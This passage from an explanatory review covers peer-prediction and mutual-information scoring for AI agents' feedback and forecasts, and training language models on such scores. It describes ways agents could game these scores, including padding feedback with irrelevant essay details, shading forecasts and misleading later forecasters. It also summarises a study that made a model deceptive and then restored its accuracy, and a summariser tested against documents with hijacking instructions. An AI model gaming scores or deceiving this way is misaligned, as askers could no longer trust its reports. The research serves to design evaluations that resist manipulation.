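| "The argument changes sides halfway through" | 10% | ln(0.10 / 0.02) = 1.61 |
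| "Good work, but some parts could be clearer" | 2% | ln(0.02 / 0.02) = 0 |
| "The argument is consistent throughout" | 1% | ln(0.01 / 0.02) = −0.69 |

The gain is called *pointwise mutual information* (PMI). It measures how much the log-probability of the peer's text *y* rises once the model has seen the agent's text *x*:

PMI(*x*, *y*) = ln Pr(*y* | *x*) − ln Pr(*y*)

The average gain over many essays is the mutual information between the agent's feedback and the peer's.

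Language models process text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. To score a paragraph, the asker puts the agent's text in the prompt, feeds the model the peer's paragraph and records the probability of each token given the tokens before it. The logarithms of these probabilities add up to ln Pr(*y* | *x*). Repeating this without the agent's text gives ln Pr(*y*). Both probabilities are extremely small for a paragraph of 100 tokens, but the difference between their logarithms is moderate. If the agent's text makes every token 2% more probable, the difference is 100 × ln 1.02, or about 2.

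Some commercial providers don't reveal token probabilities. *PromptNCE* (Woodrow and Piech, 2026) tested whether a model can estimate the gain when asked directly for probabilities. One test used a word-association study in which 94% of people who saw "shove" responded with "push". "Push" made up only 0.05% of all responses, so the PMI is ln(0.94 / 0.0005) = 7.54. Across three datasets, the best methods' estimates had rank correlations of 0.58 to 0.78 with the values from human data (1 would mean the same order).

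On two of the datasets, the main difficulty was estimating the base rate, Pr(*y*). A model may estimate accurately how common "push" is in English but not how common it is in a particular study. When Woodrow and Piech supplied the true base rates for the word pairs, their method's correlation rose from 0.70 to 0.88. Errors in Pr(*y*) matter less when the asker scores several agents against the same peer text, because they change every agent's score by the same amount.

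### The first mechanisms for text

*Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to supply the prior that Miller and colleagues' method requires. An agent's score is ln Pr(*y* | *x*), the logarithmic score of the model's forecast of a peer's review *y* given the agent's review *x*. The score omits the base rate, Pr(*y*), because the agent can't affect it. If the model's forecasts are accurate enough, careful reading and honest reporting form an approximate equilibrium, though Lu and colleagues acknowledge that such accuracy is a strong assumption.

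They tested the method on Yelp reviews of 1,000 restaurants and on 911 reviews of 300 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2020. A model first rewrote each review in a standard format, so that reviewers wouldn't get credit for similar writing styles. Average scores fell when the researchers replaced a review with one of a different restaurant or paper, or deleted every other sentence. The results for individual reviews were much less reliable. On Yelp, where reviews are short and varied, making a review worse sometimes raised its score almost as often as it lowered it.

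Lu and colleagues also tried a version that doesn't need token probabilities. A model splits the peer's review into separate judgements and rates how strongly the agent's review supports or contradicts each one, from −3 to 3. The sum of the ratings is a rough estimate of the gain in log-probability. This version worked less well on the conference reviews.

Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard*, turned the idea into a measure called GEM, which estimates the PMI itself by subtracting the base rate. They used it to compare how well different language models review papers. Qiu and colleagues also score AI agents by gains in log-probability.

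### Removing credit for the obvious

An agent that has read only an essay's introduction can write "The essay discusses the alliances before the First World War." A careful peer may well mention the alliances too, so the sentence makes the peer's feedback more probable and earns the agent credit for almost no work.

Both research groups address this by giving the model a short summary of the item, *s*, in every prompt. The gain then becomes

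PMI(*x*, *y* | *s*) = ln Pr(*y* | *x*, *s*) − ln Pr(*y* | *s*)

Suppose the agent's sentence about alliances raises the probability that the peer mentions them from 5% to 40%, a gain of 2.08. If the summary already mentions the alliances, the model starts at 40% and the sentence adds nothing. A criticism that isn't in the summary still earns its full gain.

For conference papers, the abstract serves as the summary. Lu and colleagues replaced human reviews with reviews by GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, which they assumed were worse, and measured how far the score fell on average.

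| Replacement review | Fall without the abstract (standard deviation) | Fall with the abstract (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 10.0 (19.3) | 9.2 (14.2) |
| GPT-4 | 2.9 (20.5) | 5.4 (14.7) |

Including the abstract made it easier to tell human reviews from GPT-4's. The score differences were roughly normally distributed, so these figures imply that a human review outscored GPT-4's review of the same paper about 56% of the time without the abstract and 64% with it. These rates are high enough to reward better reviewers over many papers but not to judge a single review. It was reasonable to assume that human reviews were better than those models' reviews, but an asker would have to check this again for current models.

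Xu and colleagues compared GEM with grades that an instructor gave to students' reviews of 30 project proposals in a machine learning course. GEM's rank correlation with the grades was 0.43, or 0.48 when it included a summary of each proposal. GPT-4o, which judged the reviews directly, reached 0.54. But GPT-4o gave higher scores to conference reviews based only on a paper's abstract than to the human reviews they replaced. GEM gave the abstract-only reviews lower scores than the human ones, especially when it included the abstract.

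The content of the summary can change which reviewers score highest. Several large models outscored the average human reviewer even when the summary included the abstract. When it also listed the strengths and weaknesses that the authors had stated, the human reviewers scored highest. This suggests that the models had relied more than the human reviewers on repeating the authors' claims. For an essay, the asker could in principle include the topic, the length and the number of spelling mistakes in the summary, so that agents get no credit for mentioning them.

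GEM has two weaknesses that matter for a panel of language models. Xu and colleagues warn that the peer reviews must include original human contributions, because if GPT-4o wrote all of them, it might unfairly get the highest score. The model that estimates the probabilities can also make systematic errors. Woodrow and Piech asked a teacher to summarise what each of 100 programming students understood, and tested whether GEM would score these summaries higher than a generic one when predicting the students' code. With a model of 8 billion parameters, GEM scored the teacher's summary higher in only 27% of comparisons, and in 18% when the code came from a later attempt. Their own prompting method, which used a much stronger model, did so in 88% and 74%.

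### Asking whether two texts have the same source

In *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, Robertson and Koyejo (2025) use a method that needs no probabilities. They show a language model two texts and ask whether both seem to describe the same source. In the prompt, they tell the model to look for shared details and for overlap that would be unlikely if the sources were different.

The asker runs this test on pairs of texts about the same essay and on pairs about different essays. The *true positive rate* is the share of same-essay pairs that the model recognises as such. The *true negative rate* is the share of different-essay pairs that it correctly rejects. The score is

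true positive rate + true negative rate − 1

Suppose the model identifies 80% of the same-essay pairs and rejects 90% of the others. The score is 0.8 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.7. If the agents write feedback so vague that it could apply to any essay, the model might label every pair "same". Its true positive rate would then be 1 and its true negative rate 0, so the score would be 1 + 0 − 1 = 0.

This is Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule with the model's verdict in place of an exact match, because the score equals the rate of "same" verdicts for reports on one essay minus the rate for reports on different essays. The score estimates a form of mutual information based on *total variation distance*, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between how often each pair of reports occurs and how often it would occur by chance. In the two-grade example used earlier, each of the four differences is 0.0225,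 so half their sum is 0.045, which is what honest graders earned under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule. Correlated Agreement measures the same quantity for any number of grades. If the model compares reports badly, the average score can fall below this quantity but not exceed it, as with Schoenebeck and Yu's trained function.

Robertson and Koyejo tested the method in ten domains: two sets of translations, seven sets of summaries and one set of ICLR reviews. For each item, they gave GPT-4o-mini about 30 sets of instructions, some for faithful work or a change of style and others for distortions or minimal effort. They then compared the same-source test with direct judgements of quality, using GPT-4o-mini for both. The table shows the difference between the average scores of good-faith and problematic texts, in standard deviations. A negative number means the problematic texts scored higher.

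| Domain | Same-source test | Quality judge that sees the source | Quality judge that doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translations | 3.1 to 3.3 | 2.5 to 3.5 | −0.6 to 0.2 |
| Summaries | 5.9 to 7.2 | 2.7 to 8.1 | −0.3 to 3.3 |
| Paper reviews | 1.8 | 0.3 | −1.7 |

The judge that didn't see the source preferred the problematic texts in three of the ten domains. For one set of news stories, its scores averaged 0.12 for human-written summaries and 0.78 for summaries rewritten as conspiracy theories. When the judge was shown the source, the averages were still 0.23 and 0.70. The same-source test scored the human summaries only slightly higher than the conspiracy theories, at 0.64 against 0.62.

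Someone grading essays has the essays, so the fairer comparison is with the judge that sees the source. That judge did better than the same-source test in two domains. When Robertson and Koyejo repeated the experiment in those domains with a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, the judge again did better. Since GPT-4o-mini was a small model even when it came out in 2024, the same-source test's advantage over a good current judge may be smaller than in the table. Both methods usually became less accurate when the researchers made superficial changes to the texts, but the same-source test lost less accuracy.

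The result for individual items was weak for paper reviews, the domain closest to essay grading. Robertson and Koyejo measured how often a pair of faithful texts scored higher than a pair in which one text was problematic. This measure, the *area under the curve* (AUC), is 0.5 for random guessing. The same-source test reached 0.70 to 0.77 for translations and summaries but only 0.54 for reviews. The quality judge got 0.48 for reviews, even when it had the source. The gap of 1.8 standard deviations is much larger because it comes from averages over many comparisons.

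Low-effort reviews had an average same-source score of 0.89, almost the same as faithful reviews (0.90) and higher than real human reviews (0.82). Robertson and Koyejo point out that a review is about one-twentieth as long as the paper, so it leaves out most of the paper's content. Two careful reviewers may mention different things, while a lazy review may name the paper's topic and give the model enough to match it to its source. An asker could make the test harder by comparing only essays that answer the same question, so that agents would have to mention something more specific than the topic.

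### Why rewriting can't add information

The theoretical case for these methods rests on the *data processing inequality*. If an agent alters its text *X* into *X*′ without looking at the essay or at the peer's text *Y* again, then

I(*X*′; *Y*) ≤ I(*X*; *Y*)

where I is the mutual information. An agent therefore can't make its feedback more informative by deleting sentences, exaggerating its praise or adding stock phrases. A direct judge offers no such guarantee, since it may prefer a longer or more confident text.

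The inequality applies to the true mutual information, which the asker can only estimate. *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows that if the average score is always within 0.05 of the true value, an agent trying to exploit the score can raise it by at most 0.10 by rewriting its text. But the estimate has to be that accurate for every text an agent might write, including strange ones absent from the estimating model's training data.

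A more basic limit is that the agent can go back to the essay for details unrelated to quality. It might add that the essay has six paragraphs, quotes Bismarck twice and ends with a question. If its peer does the same, a model will easily classify both texts as describing the same essay, and the agents could score close to 1 without saying whether the essay is any good. The inequality doesn't rule this out because it covers only changes to what the agent had already written, and these details come from the essay. Robertson and Koyejo acknowledge the problem but didn't test agents that tried to exploit it. They recommend using the score alongside other judgements of quality.

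The asker can reduce the problem by limiting the length of the feedback, having a model remove pure description before scoring, or putting the obvious details in the summary. None of these measures helps an agent that notices something its peers miss, like the allusion in the earlier example.

Noisy peers also make a good agent look worse. Robertson (2026), in *Mutual Evaluation and Supervision without Peers*, notes that the information two agents share is generally less than the information either has about the item. Suppose an essay is equally likely to be strong or weak, and each agent independently judges it correctly 80% of the time. An agent's report then carries 0.19 units of information about the essay (using natural logarithms) but only 0.07 about the other agent's report.

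Robertson proposes scoring a language model against itself instead. The asker runs the model repeatedly on the same item and on other items, and counts how many runs it takes to get an answer that matches the first. On average, the score equals the information that the model's answers carry about the item. But this method, too, could reward a model for grading by length.

### Scoring a text claim by claim

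Splitting feedback into separate statements makes the language model's task easier. The model can decide whether an agent's text supports one statement from a peer's feedback, such as "The conclusion introduces new evidence," instead of comparing two long passages.

Xu and colleagues (2026) apply the same-source idea by comparing how well the agent's text supports two groups of statements. The first group comes from a peer's feedback on the same essay, and the second from feedback on a different essay. If the text supports 60% of the first group and 20% of the second, the score is the difference, 0.4. General remarks tend to support both groups, so they add little to the score.

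The researchers compared this version with GEM, Lu and colleagues' judgement-based method and the original same-source test on seven datasets of reviews, summaries and answers to questions. It was the most reliable of the methods based on mutual information. Direct language model judges agreed best with human ratings, but they were easier to manipulate. A direct judge may therefore be better for measuring quality when agents have no stake in the score, while the statement-based score is safer when the score is used as a reward.

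Jiang, Feng and Mehta (2025), in *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries*, use claims to decide which web pages an AI search tool should trust. Their method, *Truthful Text Summarization*, scores each page in three steps:

1. A model writes a draft answer from all the other pages and splits it into short claims. Leaving out the page under evaluation prevents it from influencing the claims used to score it.
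2. A model records whether each page supports, contradicts or doesn't address each claim.
3. The page gets a score under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, with claims in place of essays and positions in place of grades.

The tool then discards the pages with low scores and writes a final answer from the rest. An asker could score each agent's written feedback on an essay in the same way.

Jiang and colleagues tested the method on 300 questions from each of two datasets. Every question came with four reliable documents and two unreliable ones, one of which contained instructions meant to hijack the summarising model.

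| Method | Correct answers, Natural Questions | Correct answers, ClashEval |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary summary | 22.7% | 3.3% |
| Keep claims that most documents support | 34.0% | 14.0% |
| Truthful Text Summarization | 70.7% | 74.3% |

The experiment also included four documents that contradicted every claim. Majority-based scoring rewarded these documents and ranked the hijacking document above the truthful ones. Truthful Text Summarization scored the four documents near zero, just as Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule scores agents that always write A.

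The method needs a mixture of correct and incorrect claims. For two similar sources, the expected score is

2*π*(1 − *π*)*α*²*η*²

where *π* is the share of claims that are correct, *α* is the share of claims on which each source takes a position, and *η* is how much more often a source supports a correct claim than an incorrect one. Suppose each source takes a position on 60% of the claims, supporting 90% of the correct ones and 10% of the incorrect ones, so *η* is 0.8. If half the claims are correct, the expected score is 0.115, well above the cutoff of 0.06 used in the experiments. If 90% are correct, it falls to 0.041 and the tool would probably discard both sources, although they are just as reliable as before. An asker should therefore adjust the cutoff to the kind of question. A short but accurate text is also at a disadvantage, because it takes a position on fewer claims.

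The experiments favoured the method because the four reliable documents, all rewordings or summaries of the same correct answer, agreed more than independent websites or essay graders would. The method also assumes that the other sources are informative on average. If most of them repeated the same false claim, the tool could discard the one accurate source.

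## Scoring forecasts whose outcomes come late or never

Suppose a venture fund asks a panel of agents how likely each of two applicants, startups X and Y, is to succeed within ten years. The outcome will come too late for the fund to use a proper scoring rule. Some forecasts never resolve at all. For example, if the fund asks how much its money would improve X's chances, it will see what happens with the money or without it, but not both.

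### Asking about an earlier event

The simplest remedy is to ask about something that happens sooner, such as whether a startup raises another funding round within a year or reaches a certain revenue. The fund can then use a proper scoring rule.

The drawback is that the agents now forecast the earlier event instead of eventual success. Suppose X is in a fashionable industry and Y is in a dull one with better prospects. An agent might give X a 60% chance of raising a new round and a 5% chance of eventual success, and give Y 40% and 10%. Its funding forecasts would rank X first, although it thinks Y is twice as likely to succeed. A fund with records of older startups can check which early events best predicted success.

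There is some evidence that language models can pick promising founders. *VCBench* (Chen, Ternasky and colleagues, 2025) compared nine models with a market index, 1.9% of whose picks succeeded. The startup accelerator Y Combinator's success rate was 1.7 times the index's, and leading venture firms' was 2.9 times. DeepSeek-V3's was more than six times the index's, though that still means only about one pick in nine succeeded. Any such benchmark needs founders whose results are already known, so a model might have memorized some of them.

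### Linking a ten-year answer to a one-year forecast

*Choice-matching* connects the question that interests the asker to one that the asker can check. Cvitanić, Prelec and colleagues (2019), in *Honesty via Choice-Matching*, let the second question be almost any task with a reward. Here, each agent says which startup will do better over ten years, and then forecasts whether X will raise a round within a year. The agent earns

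*λS* + (1 − *λ*)*S̄*

where *S* is its own score for the funding forecast, *S̄* is the average score of the other agents that chose the same startup, and *λ* is a weight between 0 and 1.

Suppose agents that favour X put the chance of a round at 70%, and those that favour Y put it at 40%. An agent that favours X expects a 70% forecast to score 0.79 under the quadratic rule and a 40% forecast to score 0.70. It therefore does better when *S̄* comes from the agents that favour X, and it joins them by answering honestly. If *λ* is one half, an honest answer earns 0.79 on average and a false one earns 0.745.

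An agent earns nothing unless each startup has at least one supporter among the other agents. This removes the reward for agents all giving the same answer, but a panel that honestly agrees also earns nothing.

The method assumes that agents with the same answer make similar forecasts and that agents with different answers make different ones. An agent might expect X to raise money easily but Y to win in the end. Its funding forecast is then closer to those of X's supporters, so it scores better by saying X. The fund gets what is labelled a ten-year forecast but is actually an opinion about the next funding round. An agent may also claim to belong to a group because it expects that group to forecast well. In an example from Cvitanić and colleagues, a respondent to a survey about occupations might claim to be a labour economist because labour economists know how common each occupation is.

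The funding question still takes a year to resolve. In the standard version of choice-matching, agents instead forecast how many others will choose each startup, and the fund can score those forecasts immediately. This needs at least four agents when there are two possible answers.

### Scoring against the panel's average

If no earlier event is close enough to success, the fund can build a substitute for the outcome from the agents' own forecasts. There are four main ways to do this.

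| Method | What replaces the outcome | Startups needed | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy scoring | The panel's average forecast | One | The average is unbiased |
| Reciprocal scoring | The median forecast of another team | One | The other team forecasts carefully and well |
| Surrogate scoring | A peer's forecast, corrected for estimated error | Many | Agents' errors are independent and similar across startups |
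| Self-resolving market | The last forecast in a sequence | One | Later agents add enough independent information |

In *proxy scoring*, an agent that forecasts a probability *q* receives a score of 1 − (*q* − *m*)², where *m* is the average forecast of the other agents. *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules* (Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) proves that this score rewards honesty if and only if *m* is unbiased, meaning that it equals the true probability on average.

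That condition easily fails. Suppose, for example, that one startup in eleven succeeds. An agent has an 80% chance of finding an application promising if the startup will succeed and a 32% chance if it will fail, and agents form their impressions independently. By Bayes' rule, an agent that finds the application promising should forecast a 20% chance of success, and one that doesn't should forecast 3%.

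Our agent finds X promising, so it believes the probability is 20%. It thinks each peer has a 42% chance of forecasting 20% and a 58% chance of forecasting 3%, so it expects the panel to average about 10%. If the average is exactly 10%, an honest forecast of 20% earns 0.99 and a forecast of 10% earns 1. Uncertainty about the average lowers both expected scores equally, so the agent does best by reporting 10%, half of what it believes.

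A larger panel doesn't help, because the agent expects 10% from each peer and so from the average of any number of them. If the peers also shade their forecasts, the agent should shade its own further. When every agent reasons this way, all the forecasts move towards 9%, the success rate of startups in general.

Witkowski and colleagues push the average forecast *m* away from 50% by replacing it with *m*² / (*m*² + (1 − *m*)²). This makes sense when agents have separate evidence and start from even odds. For example, if two agents each forecast 68% on independent evidence, their combined evidence justifies 82%. For startups, the adjustment could make forecasts worse. It turns an average of 10% into 1.2%, although the average was low mainly because most startups fail.

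They tested the adjusted average on 98 geopolitical questions from the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament. With 30 questions, proxy scores identified the better of two forecasters an estimated 73% of the time, compared with 82% for scores based on real outcomes. With four questions or fewer, proxy scores did slightly better because they were less noisy. This supports using the method to find good forecasters, but it doesn't show how people forecast when their rewards depend on the proxy, because nobody's did. Lehmann describes a 2025 experiment by Atanasov and colleagues that tested incentives on low-probability events. Forecasts were more accurate with proxy scoring than with no incentive, and about as accurate as with scoring against real outcomes. People may not shade their forecasts as much as the theory predicts, but a language model trained on the score might learn to.

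### Predicting another team's median

*Reciprocal scoring* divides forecasters into two teams and pays each forecaster more the closer her forecast is to the other team's median. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) recommends choosing forecasters with strong track records, so that the best way to predict the other team's median is to work out the right answer.

Suppose three forecasters win a prize if they all forecast the same number of pandemic deaths over the next century. They could all say 0 without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after careful modelling. Each is an equilibrium. But if two of them know that the third always works hard, and all three expect careful work to lead to the same number, only the careful answer remains an equilibrium.

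As under output agreement, an agent has a reason to ignore information that the other team lacks. Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams whose members share what they find. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding a useful article, the team will miss it 0.5% of the time. Fifty copies of one language model are unlikely to search this independently.

In their formal model, a forecaster should report her own estimate, but the model assumes that she has no prior expectation about the answer. Startups have a known base rate, so an agent whose own estimate is 20% would again have a reason to report a number closer to 9%.

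In a June 2021 trial, 1,284 participants forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, including COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. One group knew that nobody would score their forecasts. Participants in the other two groups could win one of five $100 prizes, in one group for being closest to the real outcomes and in the other for being closest to the forecasts of 17 "superforecasters", people who had done exceptionally well in an earlier tournament. Each participant gave a median and four other percentiles.

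| Scored against | Participants | Error of middle estimate | Error of all five percentiles | Minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 |
| Real outcomes | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 |
| Superforecasters | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 |

The table gives medians. Errors are in standard deviations from the unscored group's mean, so lower is better. On the main measure, the middle estimate, the two scored groups did almost equally well (*p* = 0.40), and both beat the unscored group. On all five percentiles, the group scored against real outcomes did better than the other scored group (*p* = 0.03).

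The trial is good evidence that people will make an effort to predict the forecasts of a panel of experts. It doesn't test a setup where two teams score each other, because the superforecasters' own prizes depended on real outcomes. Lehmann adds that participants may have assumed that the panel's forecasts were close to the truth and much better than their own beliefs.

In a second study, two teams of a dozen strong forecasters did predict each other's estimates of how many Americans would die of COVID-19 under various policies. The teams' forecasts converged, and Karger and colleagues think the resulting recommendations hold up in hindsight. But nobody can observe how many people would have died under policies the government didn't adopt.

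The fund could use the same approach to estimate the effect of its investment. It would ask for X's chance of success as things stand and its chance if the fund invested immediately, then take the difference. The word "immediately" matters because, with only "if the fund invests" in the question, an agent may reason that the fund will invest only after learning something good about X, and so raise its forecast.

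### Correcting a peer's forecast for error

Liu, Wang and Chen (2020), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules*, use a peer's forecast as a poor substitute for the outcome and then correct for how poor it is. If the peer forecasts 20%, the asker draws a mock outcome that is "success" with probability 20% and "failure" otherwise. Two error rates describe how unreliable these draws are:

- *e*₁ is the chance of a mock failure when the startup will succeed
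- *e*₀ is the chance of a mock success when the startup will fail

Let *S*(*q*, 1) and *S*(*q*, 0) be the scores that a proper scoring rule would give a forecast *q* after a real success or failure. The agent's payment is then

- after a mock success: [(1 − *e*₀)*S*(*q*, 1) − *e*₁*S*(*q*, 0)] / (1 − *e*₁ − *e*₀)
- after a mock failure: [(1 − *e*₁)*S*(*q*, 0) − *e*₀*S*(*q*, 1)] / (1 − *e*₁ − *e*₀)

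Whatever the real outcome, the errors cancel and the average payment equals the score that the forecast would have earned against it.

With honest peers in the startup example, *e*₁ is 83% and *e*₀ is 8%. An agent that honestly reports its belief of 20% scores −5.72 after a mock success and 1.57 after a mock failure. It expects a mock success 10% of the time, so its expected score is 0.84, compared with 0.83 if it reported 10%. The honest report therefore scores 0.01 higher on average, the same margin by which it scored lower under proxy scoring. However, the score differs by more than seven points between a mock success and a mock failure, because a mock outcome carries so little information about the real one.

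The asker estimates the error rates from a batch of startups by drawing mock outcomes from three peers for each one. If *p* is the unknown share of startups that will succeed, then

- one given peer's draw is a success with probability *p*(1 − *e*₁) + (1 − *p*)*e*₀
- two given peers' draws are both successes with probability *p*(1 − *e*₁)² + (1 − *p*)*e*₀²
- all three draws are successes with probability *p*(1 − *e*₁)³ + (1 − *p*)*e*₀³

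The asker observes these three frequencies and solves for the three unknowns. The equations have two solutions, so the asker must also know whether more or fewer than half the startups will succeed, which is easy to judge here. An agent then does best by reporting honestly, whatever the others do, as long as their forecasts carry some information and there are enough startups and agents.

When successes are rare, the method needs a very large number of cases. Among 1,000 startups like those in the example, two given peers would both draw a success for only about nine, and all three would for about one. Multiplying the peers' forecasts together instead of drawing mock outcomes would reduce the noise, but a fund with a few hundred applicants would probably still get poor estimates. The equations also assume that agents make their errors independently. If the agents all favor confident founders,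 the method will treat that shared preference as evidence of success.

Liu and colleagues tested the rule on 14 datasets of human judgements, seven from forecasting tournaments and seven from MIT studies on subjects such as state capitals and art prices. They compared each person's surrogate score with the score based on real answers. Under the two most common scoring rules, the correlation was above 0.8 in nine datasets. Proxy scoring reached that level in at most six, Kong's determinant method in at most two, and Correlated Agreement and the Peer Truth Serum in none. Under a third rule, which depends only on how people rank the questions, all the methods did about equally well.

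This is the best evidence that any of the four substitutes can measure accuracy, though it doesn't show how people behave when the score determines their pay. The conditions were also favourable, since across the seven tournament datasets the majority was right on 86% to 96% of questions and the average number of forecasts per question ranged from 33 to 1,301.

### Scoring against the last forecast in a market

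Our agent expected its peers to average 10% because each of them had only one impression of X. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) addresses this by scoring each agent against a *reference agent* that knows more. The table shows what our agent, believing 20%, expects a reference agent to report if it combines several independent impressions but doesn't see our agent's forecast. The last column shows how much our agent loses under the quadratic rule by honestly reporting 20% instead of giving the best report.

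| Impressions the reference agent has | Forecast our agent expects from it | Cost of honesty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 0.0100 |
| 5 | 14.5% | 0.0030 |
| 10 | 17.5% | 0.0006 |
| 20 | 19.4% | 0.00003 |

With enough impressions, the reference agent will be nearly certain whether X succeeds, so its forecast is almost as good as the outcome. Averaging 20 separate forecasts doesn't have this effect, because each agent starts from the same low base rate and the average counts that base rate 20 times.

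To create a well-informed reference agent, Srinivasan and colleagues have agents forecast in sequence:

1. Each agent sees all the earlier forecasts, studies the startup and gives its own forecast.
2. After each forecast, the market closes with a fixed probability.
3. The last forecast, *r*, replaces the outcome. An agent that moved the forecast from *q*₀ to *q* earns *r* ln(*q* / *q*₀) + (1 − *r*) ln((1 − *q*) / (1 − *q*₀)).
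4. The last few agents get a flat fee instead.

The flat fee is necessary because an agent can influence the agents that forecast after it. Suppose the first agent finds X unpromising and will be paid according to the next agent's forecast. An honest forecast of 3% earns the first agent 0.0314 on average. If it forecasts 20% instead, the second agent will believe it and raise its own forecast, and the first agent will earn slightly more, 0.0316. If five more agents forecast before the market closes, their evidence outweighs the false forecast, which then loses 0.037 on average, while an honest forecast still earns 0.0314.

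To score about 20 agents and pay the last five a flat fee, the fund should close the market with probability 1 in 25 after each forecast. Each agent then has an 18% chance of receiving the flat fee. Because the ending is random, no agent knows in advance whether it will be among the last five.

Agents that all repeat the first forecast earn nothing, because none of them improves on it. This is also an equilibrium, but agents earn less in it than they would by being honest. The proof that honesty is an equilibrium assumes that agents have a common prior and that their impressions are independent given the outcome. Models that share a misconception violate the independence assumption, and the last forecast may then be confidently wrong. The proof also doesn't account for the effort of studying the startup. Late in the sequence, the forecast may already be close to 0 or 100%, so an agent that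 studies the startup carefully would earn little because it could improve the forecast only slightly.

Srinivasan and colleagues call for experiments to test their market, and the tests described above for the other three rules used human forecasters. It is therefore uncertain how well any of the four would work with language models. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, covers only forecasts that researchers can check against outcomes. The closest evidence comes from Qiu and colleagues, whose peer prediction scores were higher in subject areas where the models' answers were more accurate. Larger models also scored higher across 85 areas. These questions had known answers and may be easier to score than startups' prospects.

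A fund could get more direct evidence by running a market on whether each applicant will raise a funding round within a year. It would score the agents immediately against the last forecast, and again a year later against what happened. If the two sets of scores ranked the agents similarly, the fund would have some reason to trust the market's scores on the ten-year question.

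## Making the scores influence AI agents

A language model has no use for money, so a peer prediction score affects its reports only if someone connects the score to its behaviour. A developer can train the model to give high-scoring answers more often. Without changing the model, an asker can use the score to choose among its answers or to decide which models stay on the panel. The asker can also describe the score in the prompt, which helps only if the model tries to score well and can work out how. Training requires access to the model's weights or a fine-tuning service, while an asker can select answers or change the prompt with almost any model.

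### Training on the score

The fullest test of training comes from Qiu and colleagues, whose method uses models in three roles:

- The *source* is the agent that receives the score.
- The *target* is another agent that answers the same question.
- The *expert* is a separate model, possibly a weak one, that predicts the target's answer.

The expert predicts the target's answer twice, once with the source's answer in the prompt and once without it. The source's score is the increase in the log-probability of the target's answer when the source's answer is included, which is the pointwise mutual information used earlier for written feedback. The agents take turns as source and target, and an agent's final score is the sum of its scores as source over all targets and experts.

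The prompt presents the source and target as two students, Alice and Bob. It contains both students' answers to three earlier questions, followed by the new question and Alice's answer to it. The method then measures the probability the expert assigns to the exact wording of Bob's answer. Answers are typically 300 to 1,000 words long and include the reasoning, so the reasoning affects the score much more than the final answer does.

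Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium if all the agents and experts share a prior, and that no other equilibrium gives any agent a higher score. If priors differ, the result still holds approximately for a large enough pool of agents and experts from the same population. Neither proof covers agents that coordinate their lies.

For the training experiment, Qiu and colleagues collected 37,079 questions in 85 subject areas from existing tests. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. To restore its accuracy, they scored new answers with a single expert of only 135 million parameters and built 120,000 pairs, each with a high-scoring and a low-scoring answer. Direct preference optimisation, a standard training method, then made the model more likely to give high-scoring answers. They used the correct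 answers only to measure accuracy after training.

The training recovered most of the lost accuracy, although the expert was about one-sixtieth the size of the model. Qiu and colleagues also tried replacing the peer prediction score with direct ratings of each answer by a language model judge. This worked less well, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters.

However, the same training had little effect on models that nobody had made deceptive. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the score can undo deliberately introduced deception, but it doesn't show that the score would make an ordinary model grade essays more carefully.

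### Why a weak expert can be better

Qiu and colleagues explain that such a small expert can outperform a much larger judge because a weak expert depends more on the source. Suppose the target's answer is correct. A weak expert might give it a probability of 10% on its own and 60% after reading an honest source, a gain of ln(0.60 / 0.10) = 1.79. A strong expert might start at 90%, so even a perfect source could add only ln(1 / 0.90) = 0.11. A deceptive source also harms the weak expert's prediction more, which widens the gap between the scores of honest and deceptive sources.

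A larger expert can therefore make the scores worse. Qiu and colleagues measured the correlation between an answer's score and whether the answer was correct, for agents with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

| Size of expert or judge (parameters) | Peer prediction score | Judge's direct rating |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 360 million | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
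| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

Correlations with a yes-or-no outcome tend to be low, so the values matter less than the pattern. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, correct answers tended to score lower than wrong ones. The explanation above accounts for a weaker signal but not a reversed one. One possible reason is that a strong expert already gives correct answers a high probability and shared mistakes a low one. If the source makes the same unusual mistake as the target and raises that mistake's probability from 2% to 30%, the score is ln 15 = 2.71, far higher than a correct answer could get.

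An asker whose judge is about as capable as the agents should probably use the judge instead of peer prediction. Peer prediction is more promising when the agents are much stronger than any model the asker trusts.

The expert's size doesn't fully predict how well it works either. In another test, Qiu and colleagues compared honest and deceptive versions of Qwen2.5 7B. The honest version scored higher on 80% of questions with a 0.5-billion-parameter expert, 77% with a 1.5-billion one, 44% with a 3-billion one and 74% with a 7-billion one. They recommend trying several experts on a small set of questions with known answers. The method takes roughly two to three times as much computing time as a direct judge.

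### Subjects where the score fails

The link that Qiu and colleagues found between scores and accuracy across subject areas hides large differences between fields:

| Field | Correlation between score and accuracy |
|---|---|
| Biology | 0.82 |
| Mathematics | 0.80 |
| Physics | 0.75 |
| Humanities | 0.02 |
| General knowledge | −0.56 |

They suggest that agents' priors may differ less in scientific subjects. Another possibility is that careful solutions to the same mathematical problem resemble each other more than good answers about the same poem do.

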